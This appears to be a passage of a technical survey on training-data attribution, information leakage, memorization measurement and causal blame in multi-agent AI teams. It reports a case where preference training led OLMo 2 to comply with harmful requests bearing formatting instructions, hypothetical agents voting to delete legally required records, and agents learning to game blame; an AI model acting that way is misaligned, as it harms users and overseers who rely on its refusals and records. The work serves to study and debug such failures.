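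Researchers planted the bad data in all of these experiments, but *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a failure that nobody planted. It studies OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new and old responses, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference. In many of the most similar pairs, the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

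Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, more than a gradient-based method or a language-model judge did. Those two did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the labels on the flagged pairs cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Removing all the data from four of the 20 models that had written the training responses cut harmful responses by 84%. The ranking is based only on similarity, so the evidence that these pairs caused the behaviour comes from the retraining.

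Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary habits that models pick up in fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents, removed the 10% that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting bold formatting from every document didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold.

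Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Filtering out the flagged documents reduced it, and adding them to a training set of coding problems brought it back. Training on coding problems alone produced the other habits to some degree but didn't increase refusal.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Each document may contribute a little to a habit, so no small set is responsible. Or the model may have learned the habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. They think the second is more likely for this model, because its earlier training included a lot of assistant-style text. If so, the examples that taught the habits aren't in the fine-tuning data, and no ranking of that data could find them.

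## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

A training example's influence on a model can reveal what the example contained. For instance, a model trained on private emails might complete a user's sentence with a credit card number from one of those emails. Computer scientists were studying such leaks long before language models existed. They treat a leak as the influence of a secret on what an observer can see, and they measure it in several ways, which can give opposite answers about which of two systems leaks more.

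### Noninterference

The strictest standard is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system satisfies it if changing the secret would never change what the observer sees.

Noninterference is a condition on effects, so an output can satisfy it and still be informative. Suppose a hospital program stores each patient's diagnosis and displays the patient's ward. If the program never uses the diagnosis, it satisfies noninterference, but the ward still reveals a good deal about the diagnosis because the illness determined both. McLean draws this distinction in *Security Models and Information Flow*, where he argues that a rival standard, nondeducibility, is about information sharing rather than information flow.

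Few useful systems can satisfy noninterference. An election system has to publish a tally that depends on the secret votes, and a password checker that rejects a guess reveals that the password is something else. A language model can't satisfy it with respect to its whole training set, because a model unaffected by its data would have learned nothing. Defenders therefore need to measure how much information leaks.

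### Two programs that leak a key

The usual measure is the mutual information between the secret and the output. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Geoffrey Smith, 2009) uses two short programs to show why this measure can mislead a defender. Suppose the secret is a 64-bit key, with all values equally likely.

- The all-or-nothing program prints the whole key if it is divisible by 8, and prints 1 otherwise.
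- The nine-bit program always prints the last nine bits of the key.

The all-or-nothing program reveals all 64 bits in one case out of eight, which contributes 8 bits to the average. In the other cases, the observer learns only that the key isn't divisible by 8, which adds 0.17 bits.

| | All-or-nothing | Nine-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (Shannon leakage) | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Average uncertainty left | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
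| Chance of guessing the whole key in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The all-or-nothing program is slightly safer by Shannon's measure, but it reveals the entire key an eighth of the time. The remaining uncertainty of 55.83 bits is an average over those cases, where an observer has no uncertainty, and the rest, where an observer has almost 64 bits.

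Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum probability that a guess fails. For the all-or-nothing program it gives about 86%, close to the true 87.5%. For the nine-bit program it gives 84%, although a guess is practically certain to fail. A defender who relied on the inequality would see almost no difference between the two programs.

Smith proposes to start from the guess itself. The vulnerability of a secret S is the chance that an observer who makes the best possible guess is right, before and after seeing the output O:

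V(S) = max P(s)
V(S|O) = Σ P(o) max P(s|o)

The maximum is over possible secrets and the sum is over outputs. Min-entropy leakage is the increase in that chance, expressed in bits:

leakage = log₂ [ V(S|O) / V(S) ]

When the program has no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, this equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The all-or-nothing program has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs, which gives the 61 bits.

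One number still can't measure every threat. A program that always printed all but the last three bits of the key would also leak 61 bits. This program would be worse than the all-or-nothing program if the observer could try several guesses. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program might be worse, because the observer can tell from its output when it is safe to guess.

The total leakage from several questions also can't be calculated from the leakage of each one alone. The questions "is the password g?" and "is the password greater than g?" each leak 1 bit. But ten questions of the first kind can separate the passwords into at most 11 groups, while ten well-chosen questions of the second kind can separate them into 1,024.

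### Differential privacy

Both kinds of leakage depend on how likely each secret was to begin with. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids this by limiting how much any one record can change the output. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

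At ε = 0, no record has any effect, which is noninterference.

Suppose a survey counts the people who have a genetic disease, then adds random noise before publishing the figure. The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with a scale of 1/ε. Suppose also that ε is 0.5. If Ada's record is positive and the true count is 40, the published figure exceeds 40 half the time. If her record were negative, the count would be 39, and the figure would exceed 40 with probability 0.5 × e^−0.5, or about 30%. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.65, which equals the limit, e^ε.

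Suppose that Ada's son Byron also takes part, and that either both have the disease or neither does. An observer who knows this and all the other records knows that the true count is either 40 or 38. The figure exceeds 40 with probability 50% if the count is 40 and 18% if it is 38, a ratio of 2.72, or e^2ε. If the observer began with even odds, a figure above 40 would raise the probability that Ada has the disease to 73%. If the ratio were limited to e^ε, the probability could rise only to 62%.

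Some researchers concluded from such cases that differential privacy tacitly assumes independent records, or an observer who already knows every record but one. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that it assumes neither, because it bounds a causal effect and not an association:

Pr[O = o | do(D_i = d)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[O = o | do(D_i = d′)]

Here D_i is the record that person i submits. Setting Ada's record to negative leaves Byron's unchanged, so the count falls only from 40 to 39. The researchers prove that an algorithm is differentially private if and only if this inequality holds for every record in every possible population. Checking one population isn't enough, because an algorithm might break the limit only when two records both have a value that nobody in that population has.

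Ada's genes are a separate variable from her record. They affect the published figure through both her record and her son Byron's, so their effect can be as large as e^2ε. Byron's genes affect only his own record, so their effect is at most e^ε. Both people's genes still have the same association with the figure, because either person's genetic status reveals the other's.

The guarantee helps Ada decide whether to take part, since submitting her record changes little. Someone might still learn her status despite the guarantee, because Byron's record could help reveal it even if she stays out.

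What counts as one record also matters. Suppose 20 people forward the same email and a company trains a model on all of their mailboxes, with ε = 0.5 for each message. Applying the inequality once per copy gives a bound for the email as a whole: it can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^10, about 22,000.

### Planted secrets

Developers who train a language model without such a guarantee can measure the leakage instead. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, did this by planting secrets, which they called canaries. The tester picks a secret at random from a set R of possibilities, inserts it into the training data, trains the model, and ranks all the possibilities by how likely the model makes them:

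exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank of the planted secret)

Because the tester picks the secret at random, only its presence in the training data could systematically move it up the ranking. Exposure therefore measures a causal effect. Without memorization, exposure would typically be about 1 bit.

In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. Out of a billion nine-digit numbers, the network ranked the planted one first, which gives an exposure of 30 bits. Memorization began well before the network started to overfit, and the usual remedies for overfitting didn't prevent it.

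They also trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and extracted three of the ten real social security and credit card numbers they tested. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails, a phrase inserted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10. The phrase was about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative, but still too unlikely to extract.

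Differentially private training reduced the exposure of a planted number from 31 bits to between 1 and 3, with some loss of accuracy. It did so even when ε was a billion, a value at which the formula guarantees nothing. Differential privacy gives an upper limit on a record's effect, and the actual effect can be far below it.

Researchers still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, because a code can become slightly more likely than its alternatives even if the model never generates it.

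### Counterfactual memorization

Planted secrets show what a training process can retain, but not which real documents it did retain. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure this by comparing models that trained on a document x with models that didn't:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

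Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. The measure resembles leave-one-out retraining but averages over many random training sets. For each of three collections of text, the researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and not the other 300, so the researchers could use the same models to score every document.

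In a collection of news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a report on a student's suspension scored 0.28, and an automatically written item about share options scored 0.04. The share options item had many near-copies with different company names, so models could predict most of it without having seen it. Among 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score correlated with the number of near-duplicates at −0.39.

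In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with the start of a training text and checked whether they reproduced the rest. Models did so more often when the training data contained more copies of the text, when the model was larger and when the prompt was longer.

The sampling explains much of the difference. If a document has ten other copies, a random quarter of the data misses all ten only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so nearly all the models "trained without" the document were still trained on its text. With one other copy, three quarters of those models were trained on neither copy, so the document keeps about three quarters of the score it would have if it were unique, whereas leave-one-out retraining on the full data would give it zero.

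A low score can also mean that the models never learned a text, even though it was in their training data, as happened with many badly formatted documents. Training 400 models is infeasible for large systems. *TRAP* (2026) trains only two, on complementary halves of the data, and compares the probabilities they give to the same text. If the models are trained in the same way, the estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy when it comes from a single pair.

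### Memorization in bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, return to counting bits. A model that gives a text probability p can be used to compress it to about −log₂ p bits. The researchers define unintended memorization as the saving that the trained model makes possible beyond a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

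memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. A correct answer to a sum would show little memorization, because a good reference model could work it out too.

The researchers measured how much a model can memorize by training models on random sequences, which leave nothing to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters memorized small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average amount memorized only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

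At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a realistic number for a model of that size, this averages about 0.002 bits per token. But the same capacity could hold nearly a billion nine-digit secrets, so the low average is little assurance that the model has not memorized a particular one.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't hold in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test with random labels and a different family of transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues regard their measurement as a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the best parameters, so a defender couldn't rely on 3.6 as a maximum.

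Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to model size. They trained one-layer transformers to memorize between 45 and 49,920 random facts, with far more training and tuning than earlier studies had used. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But this slow growth applies only to parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every entity and grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so the table presumably holds much of the information, and the result conflicts less with a limit on bits per parameter than it first appears to.

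### Whether reproducing a text shows memorization

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. Models trained on small sets completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens, but those trained on large sets completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones. The researchers attribute all the large-set models' successes to generalization and conclude that reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it.

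They then tested membership inference, in which an observer uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. Success depended on the model's capacity relative to the amount of data. Random guessing scores 0.5. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, their formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three sizes of training set, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current ones are, the formula predicts 0.5. The prediction is for the average text, and an observer may still be able to identify some texts as training data.

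In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accept that a reproduced text proves nothing by itself, but argue that it is good evidence when compared with a matched control. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. The table shows how often the model continued the training passages word for word, and a false-positive rate estimated from the later passages. The estimate adds one to the number of matches among the later passages to allow for chance.

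| Length of continuation | Training passages | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For short continuations, about 24% of the apparent extractions would be expected even if the model had never seen the text. For long continuations, the later passages produced only one match, and that passage overlapped with the training data.

A stricter test scores each passage by the probability of its continuation rather than by a yes-or-no match. To keep false positives to 0.1% with 5,000 controls, the researchers set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score and counted only training passages that scored above it. After subtracting the false positives, the memorization rate was 2.64% for 50-token continuations and 1.06% for 10-token ones, the reverse of the order in the table.

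The test for a single book compares it with a newer book by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text would never appear in practice. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of 10⁻²¹, and at a thousand attempts a second, a passage that unlikely would take about seven times the age of the universe to produce. Within 100,000 attempts, an observer could expect to extract 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing for small differences.

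A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also makes this point, and cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. This wide range suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the method used.

Cooper and colleagues also object that Morris and colleagues didn't account for near-copies of training text among the sequences they treated as unseen. The matched comparison shows that the model has seen a text in some form, which may be a near-copy. Unlike counterfactual memorization, it doesn't show that the model would behave differently if a particular copy had been left out of its training data.

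### Common texts and rare records

The measures can diverge widely, as two hypothetical items in a training set of a million documents show. The first is a famous passage that appears in 1,000 of the documents. A model trained without it would need 200 bits to encode it, while the model trained on the full set needs 10. The second is a nine-digit account number that appears in a single form letter, and the model trained on the full set completes it correctly.

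| | Famous passage | Account number |
|---|---|---|
| An observer can extract it | Yes | Yes, with the right prompt |
| Bits memorized | 190 | 30 |
| Bits lost if one document goes | About 0 | 30 |
| Bits lost if every copy goes | 190 | 30 |
| Bits memorized, per document in the training set | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |

The model's ability to reproduce the passage doesn't depend on any one document, but its ability to reproduce the account number depends entirely on the letter. Differential privacy also distinguishes these cases. With ε = 0.5 per document, the chance that a model outputs the number could be at most 1.65 times what it would be without the letter, or less than two in a billion. The chance that it outputs the passage could be up to e^500 times what it would be without any of the documents that contain it, a limit too large to have any effect.

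Even counterfactual memorization can understate the risk that a model will reveal the number, because it averages over all the tokens in a document. If the letter has 300 tokens and only the three that spell out the number are hard to predict, the letter's score can't exceed about 0.01, which is lower than the score for the item about share options.

Averaging over training runs also hides rare leaks. Suppose the model memorizes the number in only one run in a hundred, and the observer can tell when it has. The Shannon leakage is then 0.3 bits, so the number seems to have almost no influence, like the rare trigger. But the observer's chance of guessing the number has risen from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which is a min-entropy leakage of 23 bits.

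## Assigning a failure to one agent in a team

Suppose eleven AI agents manage a company's servers and decide by majority vote. They vote 11 to 0 to delete records that the law requires the company to keep. The proposal would still have passed 10 to 1 if any one agent had opposed it, so a test of counterfactual dependence does not identify any agent as a cause of the deletion.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure for such cases. If an action is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

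1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that action. Here five other agents would have to switch sides before one more vote could defeat the proposal, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

For the Shapley value, let v be 1 if a group contains at least six votes in favour and 0 otherwise. If agents join the group one at a time in random order, the sixth to join gets the credit. Each of the eleven agents is equally likely to be sixth, so each gets 1/11.

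If the vote had been 6 to 5, any of the six supporters could have defeated the proposal by switching, so each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. The proposal would pass only once all six supporters had arrived, so each would have a Shapley value of 1/6. The opponents would get 0 on both measures.

| For each agent in favour | 11 to 0 | 6 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | No | Yes |
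| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/11 | 1/6 |

Shapley values divide a fixed total, whereas the degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second. The Shapley values also depend on how v treats absent agents. If absent agents tossed a coin instead of counting as opponents, the proposal would pass half the time with nobody's vote fixed, so each agent in the unanimous vote would get only 1/22. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that people allocate responsibility roughly in line with the degree of responsibility.

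Both measures shrink as a team grows. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/501, so a designer could make every agent's share negligible by adding more agents. These small shares would be misleading if the agents were copies of one model and always voted alike. If they approved half of all proposals, any one vote would have 1 bit of mutual information with the outcome, although switching it alone would never change the outcome. The model is a common cause of all the votes, so if a different model would have voted against the deletion, the choice of model has a degree of responsibility of 1.

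### Overdetermination and preemption

The unanimous vote of the eleven agents is overdetermined, since any six votes were enough. All the votes counted towards the result in the same way, so it seems fair to treat the agents alike.

In a case of preemption, one agent might send a command that deletes the records, and a second agent might send the same command a moment later and find nothing to delete. If the first agent had done nothing, the second would have deleted the records, so the loss doesn't depend on either command. But only the first command caused it. Suzy's and Billy's rocks and backup heads in a network raise the same problem. A good definition should count every vote in the unanimous decision as a cause, but only the first of the two commands.

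### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out to define actual causes, which are causes of one particular event, such as this loss of records. They published a first definition in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. In the revised version, X having the value x is a cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did happen.
2. (a) There are settings of some other variables, which may differ from their actual values, under which changing X would prevent the outcome.
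   (b) With X at its actual value, the outcome still happens under those settings. This must remain true if only some of the settings apply, and if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
3. Nothing in the cause is superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Condition 2(a) is counterfactual dependence with permission to change the circumstances. Condition 2(b) limits that permission.

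Consider one agent in the unanimous vote, and suppose five others switch sides. The vote is now 6 to 5, so switching this agent's vote too would defeat the proposal, which satisfies 2(a). If this agent stays in favour, the proposal passes whether all five others switch or only some of them do, which satisfies 2(b). The same holds for every agent, so each of the eleven votes is a cause.

The model needs variables for whether each agent sent its command and whether each command deleted anything. The first command is a cause because the loss depends on it if the second agent sends nothing. The second command meets 2(a) in the same way if the first agent sends nothing. But the second command actually deleted nothing, and 2(b) requires the loss to still occur when the variable for that deletion is set back to its actual value. The records then survive even though the second agent sent its command,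 so 2(b) fails and the second command is not a cause.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the test. It allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values, which makes condition 2(b) unnecessary. The first command passes because, with the second command held to deleting nothing, as actually happened, the records would survive without the first. The second command fails because the loss doesn't depend on it, whichever variables are held fixed.

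Under this version, a single vote in the unanimous decision is no longer a cause. Any six votes together are a cause, so each vote is part of a cause.

| | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of eleven, 11 to 0 | Cause | Part of a cause |
| One vote in favour, 6 to 5 | Cause | Cause |
| First delete command | Cause | Cause |
| Second delete command | Not a cause | Not a cause |

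The change also removes some odd results. Suppose option A beats option B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 definition, adding a third option that nobody chooses makes B's two voters causes of A's victory. If eight of A's voters moved to the third option, A would beat it by only 9 to 8, and one of B's voters could force a tie by moving there too. The 2015 definition doesn't allow this shift, so B's voters are not causes.

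### Objections to the definition

The verdicts depend on the model. If the model of the two commands records only whether each agent sent one and whether the records disappeared, the two agents play identical roles, and no definition based on that model can distinguish them. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence as a strength because it focuses disputes on which model better describes the situation. A lawyer who wants to show whose bullet killed someone presents evidence that differs between the two suspects, such as the side on which the bullet entered. For agents, a server log showing which command deleted the records would provide such evidence.

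Agreement on what happened may still not settle which agent caused a failure. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the 2005 definition, B is a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. Under the 2015 definition, only A is a cause in either case, although B would typically count as a contributor in law.

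A second objection is that the equations leave out what is normal, which people consider when they judge causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin decides not to poison it. The person survives if there is an antidote or no poison, so the equations are the same as in the "or" system with both inputs on. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is therefore a cause of survival, which most people would deny. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that a theory of causation also needs a theory of what is normal.

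In the later version of this theory, the analyst ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and the test may use only situations at least as normal as the actual one. This restriction limits who can be blamed for a failure to act. If a hundred doctors could have treated a patient and none did, the analyst would blame only the doctor assigned to the case. Likewise, if many agents had access to a payment and none reviewed it, the analyst could single out the agent assigned to review it.

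An analyst might be able to deny any causal claim by ranking the inconvenient situations as abnormal. Halpern accepts that normality gives the analyst more freedom, but replies that psychology and law limit the reasonable choices. People treat an event as more normal if it is frequent, morally acceptable or in line with a convention, and legal standards can settle what counts as normal for a product. Agent teams often have written roles and permissions, which could also limit the analyst's choices if they were written before the failure.

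The third objection is that the test can require too much computation. With 30 other variables, there are more than a billion ways to choose which ones to freeze. Halpern proves that testing a single factor under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The 2001 definition is even harder to test because the analyst must also check the equivalent of condition 2(b). The full search is still feasible for small models, and sampling can replace it in larger ones.

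### Blame and what an agent knew

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is calculated from the actual facts. Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting, given the situations it considered possible. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

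The average can also cover different kinds of causal situation. Suppose Suzy, before throwing her rock, considers four possibilities equally likely: the bottle is already broken, the two rocks will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8.

Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care about what someone should have known. A doctor who never learned of a drug's well-documented side effects is not to blame given what they actually believed, but is very much to blame given what a competent doctor would have believed. Anyone assessing an AI agent similarly has to decide whether to count only the text in its prompt or also a warning in a file it should have opened. The measure of blame leaves out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had, so it doesn't settle moral blame.

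### Influence between learning agents

Instead of judging one failure, an overseer may want to know which agents generally influence the others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned such a measure into a training reward. After agent k takes action a, they compute how another agent j would have responded to each action k could have taken. The reward is the relative entropy between j's actual response probabilities and the average over those alternatives:

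Σ p(b|a, z) log [ p(b|a, z) / Σ p(a′|z) p(b|a′, z) ]

The outer sum is over j's actions b, the inner sum is over k's possible actions a′, and z is j's situation, including its memory. This is the specific total effect from the two-input systems, calculated within one situation. Its average over the actions k normally takes is the conditional mutual information between the two agents' actions.

The researchers added this reward to the ordinary one in two games where selfish play hurts the group. In one, agents have to clean a river before apples can grow. The team's total reward in that game rose from 89 to 392 with the best variant of the method, and in the other game it rose from 485 to 1,073. One agent in the river game learned to move only when it was going to an apple, so the others could learn from its movements about apples they could not see.

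Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also influence others in harmful ways. They argue that this can't happen through a separate message channel, because the listener earns no influence reward and will ignore messages that don't help it. This assumes the listener can learn which messages to ignore, and a channel that is useful on average could still carry an occasional harmful message. In the 2026 paper *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent instead seeks control over its own future and treats the others as interference.

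As with the rare trigger, an agent can also look uninfluential because it nearly always sends the same message. If a coordinating agent sends "continue" 99% of the time and "stop" 1% of the time, and a worker always obeys, the mutual information between message and response is only 0.08 bits.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) raise this objection in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*. They instead compare the response to the actual message with the average response to messages drawn uniformly by intervention. The coordinator then gets 1 bit for either message. They applied the measure to pairs of agents choosing the better of two tools for a fruit, where one agent saw the tools and the other saw the fruit. Communication raised accuracy from 88.5% to 97.4% in agents with memory. The agent that saw the fruit had more influence (3.0 compared with 1.8), probably because the other agent made most of the final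 choices and needed information about the fruit.

Measuring influence with uniform messages shows what an agent could do to its teammates. If the coordinator never sent "stop" during a failed run, its power to do so doesn't show what caused the failure, but may still matter to an overseer deciding what access to give it.

### Blame in a sequence of decisions

Most teams act over many steps, and one agent's choice affects what later agents can achieve. In 2021, Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues compared ways of dividing blame in this setting and found that Shapley values can penalise an agent for improving.

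For example, one agent chooses a plan and a second carries it out. A bold plan scores 10 if the second agent does its job well and 0 if it does it badly. A cautious plan scores 1 either way. The first agent chooses the bold plan and the second does badly, so the team scores 0. Let v be the amount the team would gain if only the agents in a group changed to their best choices:

| | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
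|---|---|---|
| Team's score | 0 | 1 |
| Gain if only the planner changes | 1 | 0 |
| Gain if only the second agent changes | 10 | 0 |
| Gain if both change | 10 | 9 |
| Planner's blame (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Second agent's blame | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The planner raises the team's score by switching to the cautious plan but receives nine times as much blame. An agent trained to avoid blame would therefore learn to choose the worse plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed a method that avoids such incentives but leaves some of the loss unassigned. In 2022 they extended actual causation to sequential decisions and argued that an agent's ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility should also be taken into account.

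### Failed teams of language models

Researchers who debug teams of language-model agents mostly look for a "decisive error". *ReCast* (2026) counts an error as decisive if the team succeeds when it continues from a corrected version of that action, with all earlier steps unchanged. More than one step can pass this test, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual convention of choosing the earliest.

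This definition has limits when agents vote. Suppose eleven agents vote independently. If the result is 6 to 5, all six votes in favour are decisive, and the convention is to blame the agent whose vote comes first in the log. If the result is 11 to 0, no vote is decisive, so there is no correct answer. But if the agents vote in turn and copy the first vote, correcting that vote changes all the others, so the first agent is decisive even when the decision is unanimous.

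Chance also affects the test, as it does in the hint experiments, because some reruns would succeed without any correction. An overseer therefore needs to compare repeated reruns with the correction to repeated reruns without it.

The standard data set is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems, some built by hand and others generated by an algorithm. Each annotation names the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explains the choice. The best of the original methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but no method found the right step in more than 14.2%.

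The two figures measure tasks of different difficulty. If five agents acted equally often in a 50-step log, random guessing would find the agent 20% of the time and the step 2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can name the right agent but choose the wrong one of that agent's steps, which is little help to someone who has to fix the error.

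Most methods don't rerun the team. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a language-model judge that reads the log and estimates which correction would have saved the task. The judge can read the whole log at once or step by step until it finds the error. In 2025, Alva West and colleagues prompted a judge to work through a correction and predict its consequences. This raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step to about 47% on the generated systems and 29% on the hand-built ones. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods still often analyse failures superficially and do worse on long logs.

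Part of the difficulty may be that the studies don't all define the target the same way. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which also uses 184 failed runs, defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. An action can contribute without being decisive in *ReCast*'s sense. If a planner gives the wrong date and a booking agent independently chooses the wrong airport, both errors contribute, but correcting either alone leaves the trip wrong.

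### Estimating actual causes by sampling

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, September 2026) presents a framework meant to make actual causation practical for larger models. Its introductory example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and is refused a loan. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not change the decision, because a man with bad credit would fail the check and a woman with good credit would still be rejected. SHAP splits the responsibility roughly evenly between gender and credit, but the bank never looked at Alice's credit. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that she failed no credit check and changes only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the actual cause.

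Halpern's definition tests whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause under at least one choice of fixed variables. The new measure, probabilistic causal impact, instead averages over many choices, with weights that the analyst sets. For each choice, it combines whether the outcome would have changed if the suspected cause had taken a different value and whether the outcome would have persisted with the actual value. This gives a graded score that a computer can estimate by random sampling. The method wrongly ranks Alice's credit above her gender unless some variables are held fixed.

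In a synthetic test, the scores matched the actual-causation verdicts in all ten comparisons. The method also worked on models too large for an exact search to finish within an hour. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a factor has a positive score exactly when it is an actual cause.

Sampling can miss a dependence that appears only for a rare choice of which variables to hold fixed. In the worst case, finding it takes as much work as the exact search. The analyst also needs a causal model that can generate counterfactual outcomes. Overseers of language-model teams can get some of these outcomes by rerunning the agents, but each sample may then require a long and expensive run.

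### Repair and blame

An overseer who wants to repair a team needs to know which change would prevent similar failures. The most direct measure is the average causal effect of a proposed correction on the failure rate, estimated from reruns on many tasks. For a single failure, the decisive-error test finds one correction that would have prevented it, if such a correction exists. If none exists, the overseer can use the degree of responsibility. A degree of 1/6 means that a repair must change at least six votes, or something those votes have in common.

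Assigning blame for a past failure first requires a test of actual causation, because an agent whose action played no part in the loss shouldn't be blamed for it. The degree of responsibility then accounts for how many others were involved, and the degree of blame accounts for what the agent knew or should have known. Shapley values suit the narrower task of dividing a fixed cost, as long as the agents can't learn to manipulate their shares.

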